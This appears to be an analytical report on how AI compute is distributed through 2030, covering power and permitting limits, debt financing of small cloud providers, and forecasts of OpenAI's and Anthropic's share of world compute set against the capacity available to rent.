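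Chips are improving faster at some jobs than their peak speed suggests. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. Outsiders who want to run models therefore gain more from new chips than the H100e figures indicate, but so do the labs. Even so, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

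### Power

The International Energy Agency expects data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly twice what they used in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or an extra 44 GW of continuous demand.

OpenAI's target of 30 GW by 2030 is hard to reconcile with that projection. Meeting it would require about 28 GW more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or at least 34 GW more including cooling. Even if the sites averaged only 70% of full power, OpenAI alone would account for more than half of the projected growth in AI's electricity use worldwide. Either OpenAI will fall well short of its target or the agency's projection is too low.

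Grid connections are a major limit on growth. A utility may have to build lines and substations before it can serve a large new site, and the equipment is scarce. The agency says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and it does not expect all of them to go ahead.

Many developers plan to avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. Cleanview, which tracks data centers and power projects, counts more than 100 GW of such capacity announced in the United States. Texas alone has granted data centers permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026).

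Power probably slows the labs more than the rental market, because a cloud company that needs 10 MW can look for space in an existing building. But data center operators want to see a reliable customer and a lender before they rent space to a new neocloud, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, SemiAnalysis, 2026). A small cloud may therefore fail to get space because of its finances, even where there is enough electricity.

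### Permission to build

Opposition to data centers became a major political issue in the United States in 2026. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November on a campaign that backed limits on construction, and that voters approved dozens of measures to restrict AI infrastructure. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the US share of the world's AI compute installed since 2022 at 72%.

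Texas, where OpenAI has Abilene and two unfinished Stargate sites, is an example of how a pause can work in practice. Gas plants are one source of opposition there. A handful of the largest planned projects would emit more than 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Baddour's *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (2026). The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026) reports that regulators let data centers start up hundreds of pollution sources without public notice or environmental review.

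In September, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to pause all permits related to data centers, but two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). Cleanview saw no new permits for data center gas plants for almost two months, so the 35 actions were probably of other kinds.

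After Abbott lost the November election, his administration started approving permits again (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). Within days, Texas had approved about 5 GW of additional gas power. One permit lets SpaceX install 35 mobile gas generators (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*).

The largest known beneficiary was OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County. On November 19, the power company VoltaGrid received a permit for 620 gas engines there, totaling 2,582 MW. That is more than the campus's projected 2.0 GW, presumably so that some engines can be shut down for maintenance. An earlier permit covered only 709 MW, which would probably have been enough for the buildings due by the end of 2027, so a longer pause would mainly have threatened the capacity due in 2028.

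The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised another pause until the state sets stricter rules. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and Thomas expects Texas to approve another 4 to 8 GW before then. Hinojosa has said she can't stop data centers that already have permits, so a new pause would protect companies that applied early, including OpenAI's partners and SpaceX, and shut out those that come later.

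Cleanview estimates that newly elected governors could pause 41% of the data centers planned across the country. That is an upper limit, since few governors are likely to stop everything they can. While chips are scarce, suppliers could sell those meant for paused sites to sites that already have permits, including sites abroad. Some might go to neoclouds, but labs with delayed campuses would also be trying to rent that capacity.

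Two days after the elections, OpenAI promised to publish construction plans in advance, to stop asking local officials for broad secrecy agreements, and to use less power when the grid is under strain. It also repeated an earlier promise to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need. These promises may win over some communities, but they don't remove the risk of delay, and OpenAI is reportedly already reviewing its plans for 2027.

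OpenAI also wants lawmakers to require every developer to cover its own electricity costs. A large lab could absorb those costs more easily than a small cloud company could, so rules written in response to the labs' campuses may make it harder for their smaller competitors to build.

### Borrowing to buy chips

AI shares fell sharply in the fall of 2026. On November 5, the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

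Bonds fell too, but by very different amounts, which shows that investors don't consider the labs' suppliers equally safe. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) describes a Reuters analysis of the spreads on 110 bonds, meaning the extra interest investors demand over a very safe bond. Over three months, the median spread rose 1.18 percentage points for data center projects but only 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The spread for Oracle, which supplies most of the Stargate sites and has heavy debts, rose 1.78 points.

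Higher interest rates alone wouldn't stop most projects, but a company can't survive a lender's refusal to lend at all. In SemiAnalysis's model of a neocloud, raising the cost of borrowing from 5.62% to 10% cuts the company's profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. At that ratio, an extra 1.18 percentage points of interest would cut the margin by about 2.5 points, which a company can survive.

Lenders often refused small clouds even before shares fell. Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in July that lenders would finance a cluster only if a company with a strong credit rating had agreed to rent it or guaranteed the payments, usually for five years. They called financing one of the biggest obstacles to making compute widely available. SemiAnalysis sells advice to these lenders, so it has a reason to stress how difficult the loans are to judge, but interest rates support the claim. CoreWeave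 paid about 5.9% on a loan backed by Meta's promise to pay, compared with about 10% on bonds without such backing, and a smaller neocloud would pay more.

Lenders began taking more risk over the summer. In August, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against customer contracts that average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). CoreWeave will have to renew those contracts or find new customers to cover the loan's last two years. *AI Compute Financings*, by the credit rating agency KBRA, explains that this is risky because a cluster loses much of its appeal when better chips arrive, while a well-located building with power can stay valuable for decades.

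Reuters reported that by November some banks were reluctant to lend even when Anthropic or Google guaranteed the payments. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and the change was only a few days old. The longer-term problem is that lenders already hold a lot of AI debt. Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026. Small clouds have to compete with them for the same lenders.

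Elon Musk said in October that debt markets were almost completely closed to companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, quotes him as predicting that many of the more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge. Musk's company SpaceX competes with them. His claim about debt markets was too strong, since Nebius dropped plans for a bond that month but still got a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* reports that the two banks are trying to make room for more lending by paying investors to take on part of the risk of their AI loans.

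SpaceX found lenders for a $43 billion deal in which another company buys Nvidia chips and SpaceX pays quarterly to use them. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) reports that the lenders worried about whether they could recover and resell the chips if SpaceX stopped paying. Evidently, a company with revenue from rockets and satellite internet can still borrow on a scale that no small cloud provider can match.

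Nvidia is trying to help smaller clouds, or neoclouds, by promising to rent their chips at agreed prices for about six years if no one else will. In return, it takes a share of any rent above those prices. In SemiAnalysis's example, the guaranteed price in the first year is $3.68 per chip-hour and customers pay $6.75. If Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, it gets $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52.

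Nvidia's guarantees could help outsiders more than any other change in the market, because a neocloud with a guarantee can rent to many small customers for short periods and still satisfy its lender. But Nvidia is already backing OpenAI's Ohio campus, and it can't back everyone. If investors come to doubt Nvidia's finances, its guarantees will be worth less to the companies that depend on them.

### Have lenders cut their advance rates?

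An advance rate is the share of the chips' value that a lender will provide. The borrower has to find the rest, so a small cut in the rate can greatly reduce how much it can buy. With $25 million of its own money, a cloud company can buy $100 million of chips at an advance rate of 75%, but only $62.5 million at 60%. If its share price also falls, it has to sell more shares to raise the same $25 million.

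Claims that lenders cut these rates in the fall of 2026 have no clear original source. The closest is Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (October 1, 2026), which reports that banks and investors value the chips at less than Nvidia does. Lower valuations are a reason to lend less, but the article doesn't establish that any lender had cut its rates.

The percentages in circulation are also hard to compare, because they are shares of different things.

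| Source | Loan or market | Advance rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Gravity | CoreWeave loan, August 2023 | About 70% | Value of the servers |
| lesbarclays | Typical terms, March 2026 | 50–60%, up to 70% | Price in a sale within 30 to 90 days |
| The Energy Mag | CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan, 2026 | 90% | Spending on the equipment |
| Nishball and colleagues | Typical terms, July 2026 | 70–80% | Value of the chips |

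The figures come from Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral*, the blogger lesbarclays's *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, The Energy Mag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026) and the SemiAnalysis article. The 50% to 60% range is from March, long before shares fell, and applies to the price in a quick sale, so the gap between it and the 90% figure doesn't show that lenders became much stricter. Lesbarclays puts the quick-sale price at $20,000 to $25,000 for an H100 that costs $35,000 to $40,000 new. A 55% advance on the quick-sale price is about a third of the new price.

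Meta backed the 90% loan, so it doesn't show what a small cloud can get. There is better evidence that borrowing terms differ by customer than that they have changed over time. Data Gravity reports that CoreWeave pays 2.25 points above the benchmark interest rate when the customer is a hyperscaler, but 4.5 to 5.5 points above it for weaker customers, on broadly the same hardware.

### Does scarcity favor labs with long contracts?

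A shortage of compute hurts other customers more than the labs if suppliers fill the labs' orders first. Suppose suppliers have promised 60 units of new compute to the labs and 40 to other customers, but can deliver only 80. If the labs get all 60, other customers get 20, half of what they were promised. If suppliers cut every order by the same share, other customers get 32.

Events in 2026 were closer to the first case. Labs renewed their leases on old chips while outsiders found providers sold out. By July, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted full payment in advance. Startups with plenty of cash had to accept fewer chips, longer contracts or later start dates than they wanted.

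Long contracts give a lab less protection against its own suppliers, which may deliver late or put their own needs first. Even Anthropic had to fill gaps with expensive short-term rentals. Scarcity gives the labs an advantage over outsiders, but the companies that own the chips benefit most.

### Would a funding shock free up the labs' chips?

The opposite claim is that a loss of funding would force labs to give up capacity, which others could then rent. If OpenAI gave up 10% of its fleet, it would release roughly 370,000 to 570,000 H100e, probably more than all the chips that were available at short notice in late November.

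In June 2025, xAI borrowed $5 billion on terms that let the lenders take over its Colossus cluster and rent it to other AI companies if xAI defaulted (McNulty 2026, *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*). Keeping the cluster running would be difficult. McNulty puts the failure rate of data center GPUs at about 9% a year, or about 50 failures a day among 200,000 chips. If the staff left, much of the cluster could be out of use before a new tenant arrived.

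A funding shock would reach the labs late, since Anthropic has plenty of cash and minimum payments discourage a lab from handing back chips. Small cloud companies and data center developers would run out of money sooner, because they depend on new loans for each project. When they stop building, the labs keep what they have and outsiders lose capacity that would have opened over the next year or two. The credit market of late 2026 looks like the start of this process, since investors have turned against data center projects far more than against the largest technology companies.

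If a deeper shock left a lab unable to pay its bills, the owners of the chips it rented would need new tenants quickly, so rents would probably fall. Hyperscalers might keep some of the chips for themselves, but outsiders could still rent far more compute for a year or two. Construction would slow, since lenders would have just seen one of the largest customers fail, and later supply would depend on who was still willing to pay for new data centers.

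## Forecasts of the labs' share of world compute to 2030

In three forecasts published since early 2025, the largest labs' share of the world's AI compute grows, assuming no such shock. The forecasts count different labs, and one covers only new chips, so their percentages can't be compared directly. None gives an individual lab's share in 2030 or the amount left for others to rent, but both can be estimated from growth rates.

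### The AI 2027 forecast and what has happened since

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI progress speeds up sharply within a few years. In its supplement *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world to have 100 million H100e by December 2027, ten times as much as in March 2025. Dean assumed that manufacturers would produce 65% more chip area each year, with packaging and memory as the main limits, and that each unit of area would become 35% more powerful each year. Together, these rates multiply the world's compute by a little over 2.2 each year.

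Dean expected each of the two or three largest labs to have 15% to 20% of the total. The detailed projection gives OpenAI 20%, Google's lab 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's lab 6%, or 65% for all five. Dean reasoned that fast-growing revenue would lead companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to build for the labs, crowding out smaller buyers.

Dean's unit is practically the same as Epoch AI's H100e, so the forecast is easy to check.

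| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 16 million running, 20 million sold |
| OpenAI's share, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 11% of chips running, 9% of chips sold |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| World compute, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 39 million running and 49 million sold, if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year |
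| OpenAI's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion budgeted |
| Leading lab's revenue, end of 2026 | $50 billion a year | Anthropic's passed $65 billion a year by September |
| World spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | Close to $1 trillion |

The forecast of world compute has been very accurate so far. If sales keep growing at the same rate, about 97 million H100e will be running at the end of 2027. Dean's main error was expecting an H100e to cost about $20,000 in 2026. At Abilene it cost about $31,000, including the buildings. Buyers paid anyway, so money has limited growth less than Dean's figures implied.

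The forecast for the largest labs may be too high. OpenAI probably has between 3.7 and 5.7 million H100e now, or 9% to 15% of the world's running chips, and Dean's figure for this period was 14%. But to have 20% at the end of 2027, OpenAI would need about 19 million H100e, at least 3.4 times what it has today. Dean expected a 20% share to take about 10 GW, which is OpenAI's own target for 2027 and one it will probably miss. With half as much power, OpenAI would have roughly 8% to 10% of the world's compute.

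Dean also wrongly predicted that xAI would use all of its own chips. Its parent company now rents most of them out, mainly to Anthropic, which Dean expected to be smaller than xAI.

### How two labs could reach 80%

The second forecast is the earlier example of two labs that quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Josh You of Epoch AI published it in May 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Starting from 20%, the labs' share grows by a third each year:

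share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

After two and a half years the two labs have 41% of world compute, and after five years they have 84%. Epoch AI rounds the first increase to a doubling and the second figure to "~80%".

Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but it expected both growth rates to continue in 2026.

The starting share was at the top of Epoch AI's range of 15% to 20%. The result changes little if the starting share is 18%, which is what the two labs had according to the medians Epoch AI published in September. Their share would then grow to 77% in five years.

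The growth rates matter much more. Newer figures from Epoch AI suggest that world compute is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If both labs still quadrupled their compute every year, their combined share would rise from 20% to 82% in three years instead of five. Slower growth in chip production therefore makes the labs' share rise faster, as long as they can keep outbidding other customers.

It also means the labs will sooner run out of chips to take over from other customers. Once they use nearly all the world's compute, their own can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that for the labs' compute to keep quadrupling after that, AI capital spending would have to more than double every year, even though a given amount of computing gets cheaper. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI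 had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

### Half of all new compute

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, made a bolder forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*). He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would get about a third of the compute added worldwide in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027, with their share reaching half by the end of 2027. He based the 2027 figure on contracts the labs had already signed.

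The labs' share of new compute differs from their share of all compute because older chips are still running, but the world is adding compute so quickly that the two soon become similar. The table combines Patel's forecasts with the efficiency that Epoch AI reports or projects for three OpenAI campuses: 1.24 million H100e per gigawatt in 2026, 2.2 million in 2027 and 2.9 million in 2028. Patel gave no firm share for 2028, so the table assumes that the labs keep getting half.

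| Year | New capacity worldwide | Share going to the two labs | Their share of all compute at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 33% | 29% |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 45% | 40% |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 50% | 45% |

Half of new compute is therefore slightly too little for the podcast's title to be correct. The two labs would need about 58% of the compute added in 2028 to have most of the world's compute by the end of that year. When the interviewer suggested that the labs could reach 100 GW by then, Patel replied that this would take 70% to 80% of the year's new compute and "may be a little difficult". He doubted that Google, Meta and Amazon would be willing to sell that much.

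Patel's estimate for 2026 also looks high. He said the labs started the year with just under 4 GW between them and would end it with more than 5 GW each. An increase from 4 to 10 GW is only a fifth of the 30 GW added worldwide. To account for a third of the added capacity, each lab would need about 7 GW by the end of the year. According to Parekh, Anthropic expects 5 GW at the end of 2026, and OpenAI's compute budget would pay for roughly 3.5 to 5.5 GW. The labs are more likely to account for a fifth to a quarter of the added capacity, which would give them a little over 20% of all compute by the end of the year.

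Contracts support Patel's view that the labs will get much more of the compute added after that. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730 billion of compute contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft is third with $71 billion. But the tally leaves out most of the compute the labs' competitors use, because Google and Meta don't need a contract to use their own chips, and smaller customers rarely announce theirs. It also counts optional purchases at full value. The two labs therefore dominate large rental deals, but the 89% figure greatly overstates their future share of compute.

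### One lab's share at the end of 2030

For an AI agent inside a lab, that lab's compute matters more than the labs' combined total. OpenAI is the best lab to project because its starting point is the best documented. It had 1.74 million of the world's 16 million running H100e at the end of 2025, or 10.9%.

If OpenAI quadruples its compute every year while the world's triples, then over five years OpenAI's compute grows by a factor of 1,024, to 1,782 million H100e, and the world's grows by a factor of 243, to 3,888 million. OpenAI's share would then be 46%. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates and adds the cost of all the compute the world would have to install in 2030.

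| OpenAI's yearly growth | World's yearly growth | OpenAI in 2030 (million H100e) | World in 2030 (million H100e) | OpenAI's share | World spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 1,782 | 3,888 | 46% | $23 trillion |
| 3× | 2.5× | 423 | 1,563 | 27% | $8 trillion |
| 2.2× | 2× | 90 | 512 | 18% | $2 trillion |
| 2× | 2.5× | 56 | 1,563 | 4% | $8 trillion |

Small differences in growth compound over five years, so they affect the result more than the uncertainty about OpenAI's starting point does. Using the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025 lowers the 46% to 33%, and using the high end raises it to 58%.

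The spending figures assume that an H100e, including its share of the building, costs $9,000 in 2030. Abilene cost about $31,000 per H100e, and the New Mexico campus should cost about $13,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the Abilene price would fall to $10,700 by 2030 and the New Mexico price to $7,700. The assumed $9,000 is roughly midway between them.

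The 46% scenario is implausible because it would require too much spending. The world would have to install about 2.6 billion H100e in 2030 alone, at a cost of $23 trillion, and OpenAI's additions would account for about half of that spending. AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output, so $23 trillion would be about a fifth of today's world economy. Electricity would be another obstacle, because the chips would need nearly 700 GW even if they did twice as much work per watt as those planned for New Mexico. That is about six times the average power that the International Energy Agency expects all data centers to use in 2030.

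The 27% scenario is hard to believe too. Its $8 trillion is within Patel's estimate of $7 trillion to $10 trillion a year for adding 100 GW annually, which includes the power plants and buildings for later years. His interviewer pointed out that such spending would be close to a tenth of the world economy. Patel thinks governments, interest rates and public opposition will keep construction below what the labs would pay for.

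OpenAI's plans imply slower growth. Its target of 30 GW by 2030 would give it about 87 million H100e at the New Mexico campus's efficiency, 50 times what it had at the end of 2025. That is growth of 2.2-fold a year. Its spending plan implies slightly less. 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that in August OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030. If spending starts at $50 billion in 2026 and grows at a constant rate, it must rise by about 57% a year to reach that total. If each dollar also buys 30% more compute every year, OpenAI's compute would roughly double annually.

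Growth in the world's compute will probably slow as well. Dean expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to slow growth in chip production from 65% a year to about 25% after 2027. If chips kept improving at the same rate, the world would have about 660 million H100e at the end of 2030, having grown 2.1-fold a year from 2025. That is close to the doubling in the table's third row, where spending in 2030 is about $2 trillion, roughly what Patel expects spending to be in 2027.

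The 18% scenario is therefore the most realistic of the four, though it requires OpenAI to meet a target that looks ambitious. If OpenAI reached only half of its target while world compute doubled every year, its share would be about 9%, slightly lower than in 2025. The 4% scenario is less likely, because other companies would have to spend trillions of dollars a year on compute while OpenAI fell behind. It could happen if OpenAI lost most of its customers to Anthropic or Google, but then another lab would have the large share.

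OpenAI's rivals also limit how far its share can rise. If all five frontier labs quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, by the spring of 2029 they would together need more chips than existed. A lab can reach 46% only if most of its rivals grow much more slowly.

### From shares to ratios

For an outsider, OpenAI's share of the world's compute matters less than the ratio of its compute to the compute for rent. The estimate of that ratio assumes that the other four labs keep their combined 27% of the world's compute and that Anthropic continues to rent its 7%. It also assumes that four fifths of the compute none of the five labs uses is for rent (the upper limit for 2025), and that 5% of those rental chips are vacant.

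| OpenAI's and the world's yearly growth | OpenAI's share of world compute | OpenAI ÷ total cloud capacity | OpenAI ÷ non-lab cloud capacity | OpenAI ÷ open capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 11% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 4 |
| 4× and 3× | 46% | 0.61 | 2.1 | 43 |
| 3× and 2.5× | 27% | 0.38 | 0.74 | 15 |
| 2.2× and 2× | 18% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 8 |
| 2× and 2.5× | 4% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1 |

In the 46% scenario, OpenAI's share of world compute rises about fourfold, from 11% to 46%. The ratio of its compute to non-lab cloud capacity rises almost tenfold, to 2.1, because the share left for everyone outside the five labs also falls, from 62% to 27%. If OpenAI then gained another ten percentage points, the ratio would double to about 4.2.

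The ratio to total cloud capacity doesn't show this effect, because everything OpenAI rents is also part of the total. The ratio to open capacity rises as fast as the ratio to non-lab capacity if the vacancy rate stays the same. But the vacancy rate also falls in a shortage, and with 1% of chips vacant instead of 5%, every figure in the last column would be five times as high.

The growth of the other labs matters as much as OpenAI's. In the 27% scenario, OpenAI has about three quarters as much compute as all cloud customers other than the labs combined. If the other four labs also tripled their compute every year, the five would have 95% of the world's compute by the end of 2030. OpenAI would still have 27%, but that would be seven times as much as those customers had.

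Dean's forecast for 2027 follows the same pattern. OpenAI's share rises from 5% to 20%, while the share used by the rest of the United States and the rest of the world outside China falls from 41% to 22%. OpenAI's compute grows sevenfold relative to theirs, from an eighth as much to nearly as much. Those users still have about six times as much compute as they had in 2024.

All of these ratios are probably too low, because they assume that the share of compute for rent is four fifths, the most it could be. In the 18% scenario, customers other than the labs would have about 226 million H100e of cloud capacity under that assumption, but the central estimate from forecasts of rental spending is 21 million. With the lower figure, OpenAI would have about four times as much compute as all those customers combined, instead of 0.4 times.

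The two methods' results differ by a factor of ten. The rental forecasts have usually been too low, and OpenAI's newer spending plan suggests that they still are. If OpenAI's spending grows by 57% a year, it will reach about $300 billion in 2030. Anthropic's existing commitments bring the total to about $420 billion, nearly all of the $430 billion market implied by Analysys Mason's latest forecast. The market will have to be larger than that unless other customers almost entirely stop renting. The other method's figure of 226 million is almost certainly too high, because much of the world's compute will belong to companies such as Meta and Google that use it themselves.

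Comparing OpenAI's compute with the world total can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with the compute outsiders rent. In the 4% scenario, OpenAI's compute grows much more slowly than the world's. But if outsiders were renting 2 million H100e at the end of 2025 and can rent 21 million in 2030, OpenAI's compute rises from about 0.9 times theirs to 2.7 times. A fall in OpenAI's share of world compute helps outsiders only if the extra chips reach the rental market.

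### Why the labs may keep gaining

Patel mainly argues that the labs can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. He puts the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year. He says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt that serves customers, and that it can spend the profit on more chips.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 roughly support this. Its revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. If it had about 4 GW on average and used 40% of that to serve customers, as Patel estimates for the labs, it earned about $42 million a year for each megawatt serving customers. Across its whole fleet, including the chips used for research, it earned only about $17 million a year per megawatt.

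This difference limits how much the labs can pay. A lab can afford a very high price for a few extra megawatts if it uses them all to serve customers, but it can't pay that price for all its compute. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so a 70% increase in the average price would have used up nearly all of its revenue. Patel thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute in 2028, at least double what they typically pay now. They could afford that only if each megawatt earned them much more than it does today, or if investors covered the difference. Long contracts help because they have already fixed the price of much of the compute the labs will use.

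Patel expects revenue per megawatt to reach $70 million to $80 million by the end of 2027, if the labs can release their best models. Both labs' revenue has been rising quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in August. Demand is also growing faster than supply, which favors the buyers who can pay the most. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold.

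The labs can also borrow more easily than small cloud companies, because their suppliers guarantee much of the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of loans for Anthropic's data centers and TPUs. Investors lent $30 billion of this with Broadcom's backing, mostly at 5.75% interest, and another $4.5 billion without that backing, at 8.5%. The lenders without backing would also be repaid last, which accounts for part of their higher rate. Even so, 8.5% is less than the roughly 10% that CoreWeave paid on bonds with no such backing.

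Broadcom and the investment firms behind the TPU deal want to finance more than 20 GW in the same way for frontier labs through 2028. The first deal covers a little over 1 GW, so nearly all of this is still a plan. Epoch AI concluded in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth. That conclusion is less secure now because lenders have since become more cautious, even about projects with guarantees.

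An AI agent inside a lab could gain compute even if the lab's total stopped growing. Patel expects the labs to move chips from serving customers to research, because a better model will eventually earn more than today's customers pay. If research's share of a lab's compute rose from 60% to 70%, research would have a sixth more compute. He thinks this shift has already begun, because Anthropic's revenue growth leveled off while it was still adding capacity. But weaker demand or lower prices could have caused the same pattern, and research's share of OpenAI's compute fell between 2024 and 2025.

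### What could narrow the gap

Labs could put more compute on the market by renting out their own clusters. SpaceX already rents out most of Colossus, and Epoch AI notes that Meta may start selling some of its capacity too. Patel points out that both companies build data centers before they have customers for them, so they can wait and rent to the highest bidder. For now, that is usually another lab. The largest known customer at Colossus that isn't a lab rents only about 3% of its compute.

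Meta could make more difference if it rented compute to ordinary companies. Half of its lab's compute at the end of 2025 was about 0.5 million H100e. Renting that out would have increased the cloud capacity available to customers other than the labs by 6% if they had 8 million H100e, or by 25% if they had only 2 million. It would also have halved the compute of Meta's own lab, without reducing that of the leading labs.

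A more important possibility is that the leading labs will grow more slowly. Parekh reports that Anthropic's capacity is due to rise from 5 GW in 2026 to 9.5 GW in 2027 and just over 15 GW in 2028. Its capacity would then grow 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, after growing 3.6-fold in 2026. If its chips do 40% more work per watt each year, its compute would grow about 2.7-fold in 2027 and 2.2-fold in 2028. With world compute growing 2.5-fold a year, Anthropic's share would peak at the end of 2027 and fall in 2028.

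However, these figures probably understate Anthropic's growth, because it usually signs contracts only 12 to 18 months before it needs the compute. Its plans have also grown quickly. In December 2025, according to 龙, the company told investors it would spend $180 billion on servers by 2029. Nine months later, it had signed agreements worth up to $517 billion over about a decade. The periods differ, but a forecast based on the December plan would have been far too low.

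A limit on total chip production would not by itself reduce the labs' share of world compute. Suppose the labs have 80% of the total, four times as much as everyone else. If their compute grows only as fast as the total, they will still have 80% a year later. Their share falls only if their compute grows more slowly than the total. That could happen if their revenue stopped growing, if regulators restricted their data centers, or if other buyers were willing to pay more for chips.

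Open-weight models give those other buyers a way to earn the money to pay for compute. A company can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download a model such as Moonshot's Kimi for free and sell its output online. Patel says almost anyone can make money this way when compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. The labs therefore have to pay more than that to outbid them for the chips. The open models are also good enough to attract customers. Epoch AI found, for example, that the best of them was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills.

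The labs' advantage shrinks further when they can't sell their best models. In August, Patel cited OpenAI's Astra, which the company was holding back, as an example of how safety concerns could reduce what a lab earns per megawatt. The delay was short, and by mid-September GPT-6 Astra was leading Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. A delay of six months or longer would help open models much more, because it would give them time to catch up with everything the labs were selling.

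Demand for open models would lead companies outside the labs to rent more compute, which would narrow the gap by that measure. It would not necessarily help a newcomer, because the companies that serve open models would use their chips for paying customers, leaving fewer chips to rent and raising the price of those that remain. The ratio of OpenAI's compute to non-lab cloud capacity could therefore fall while its ratio to the capacity still open to rent rose.
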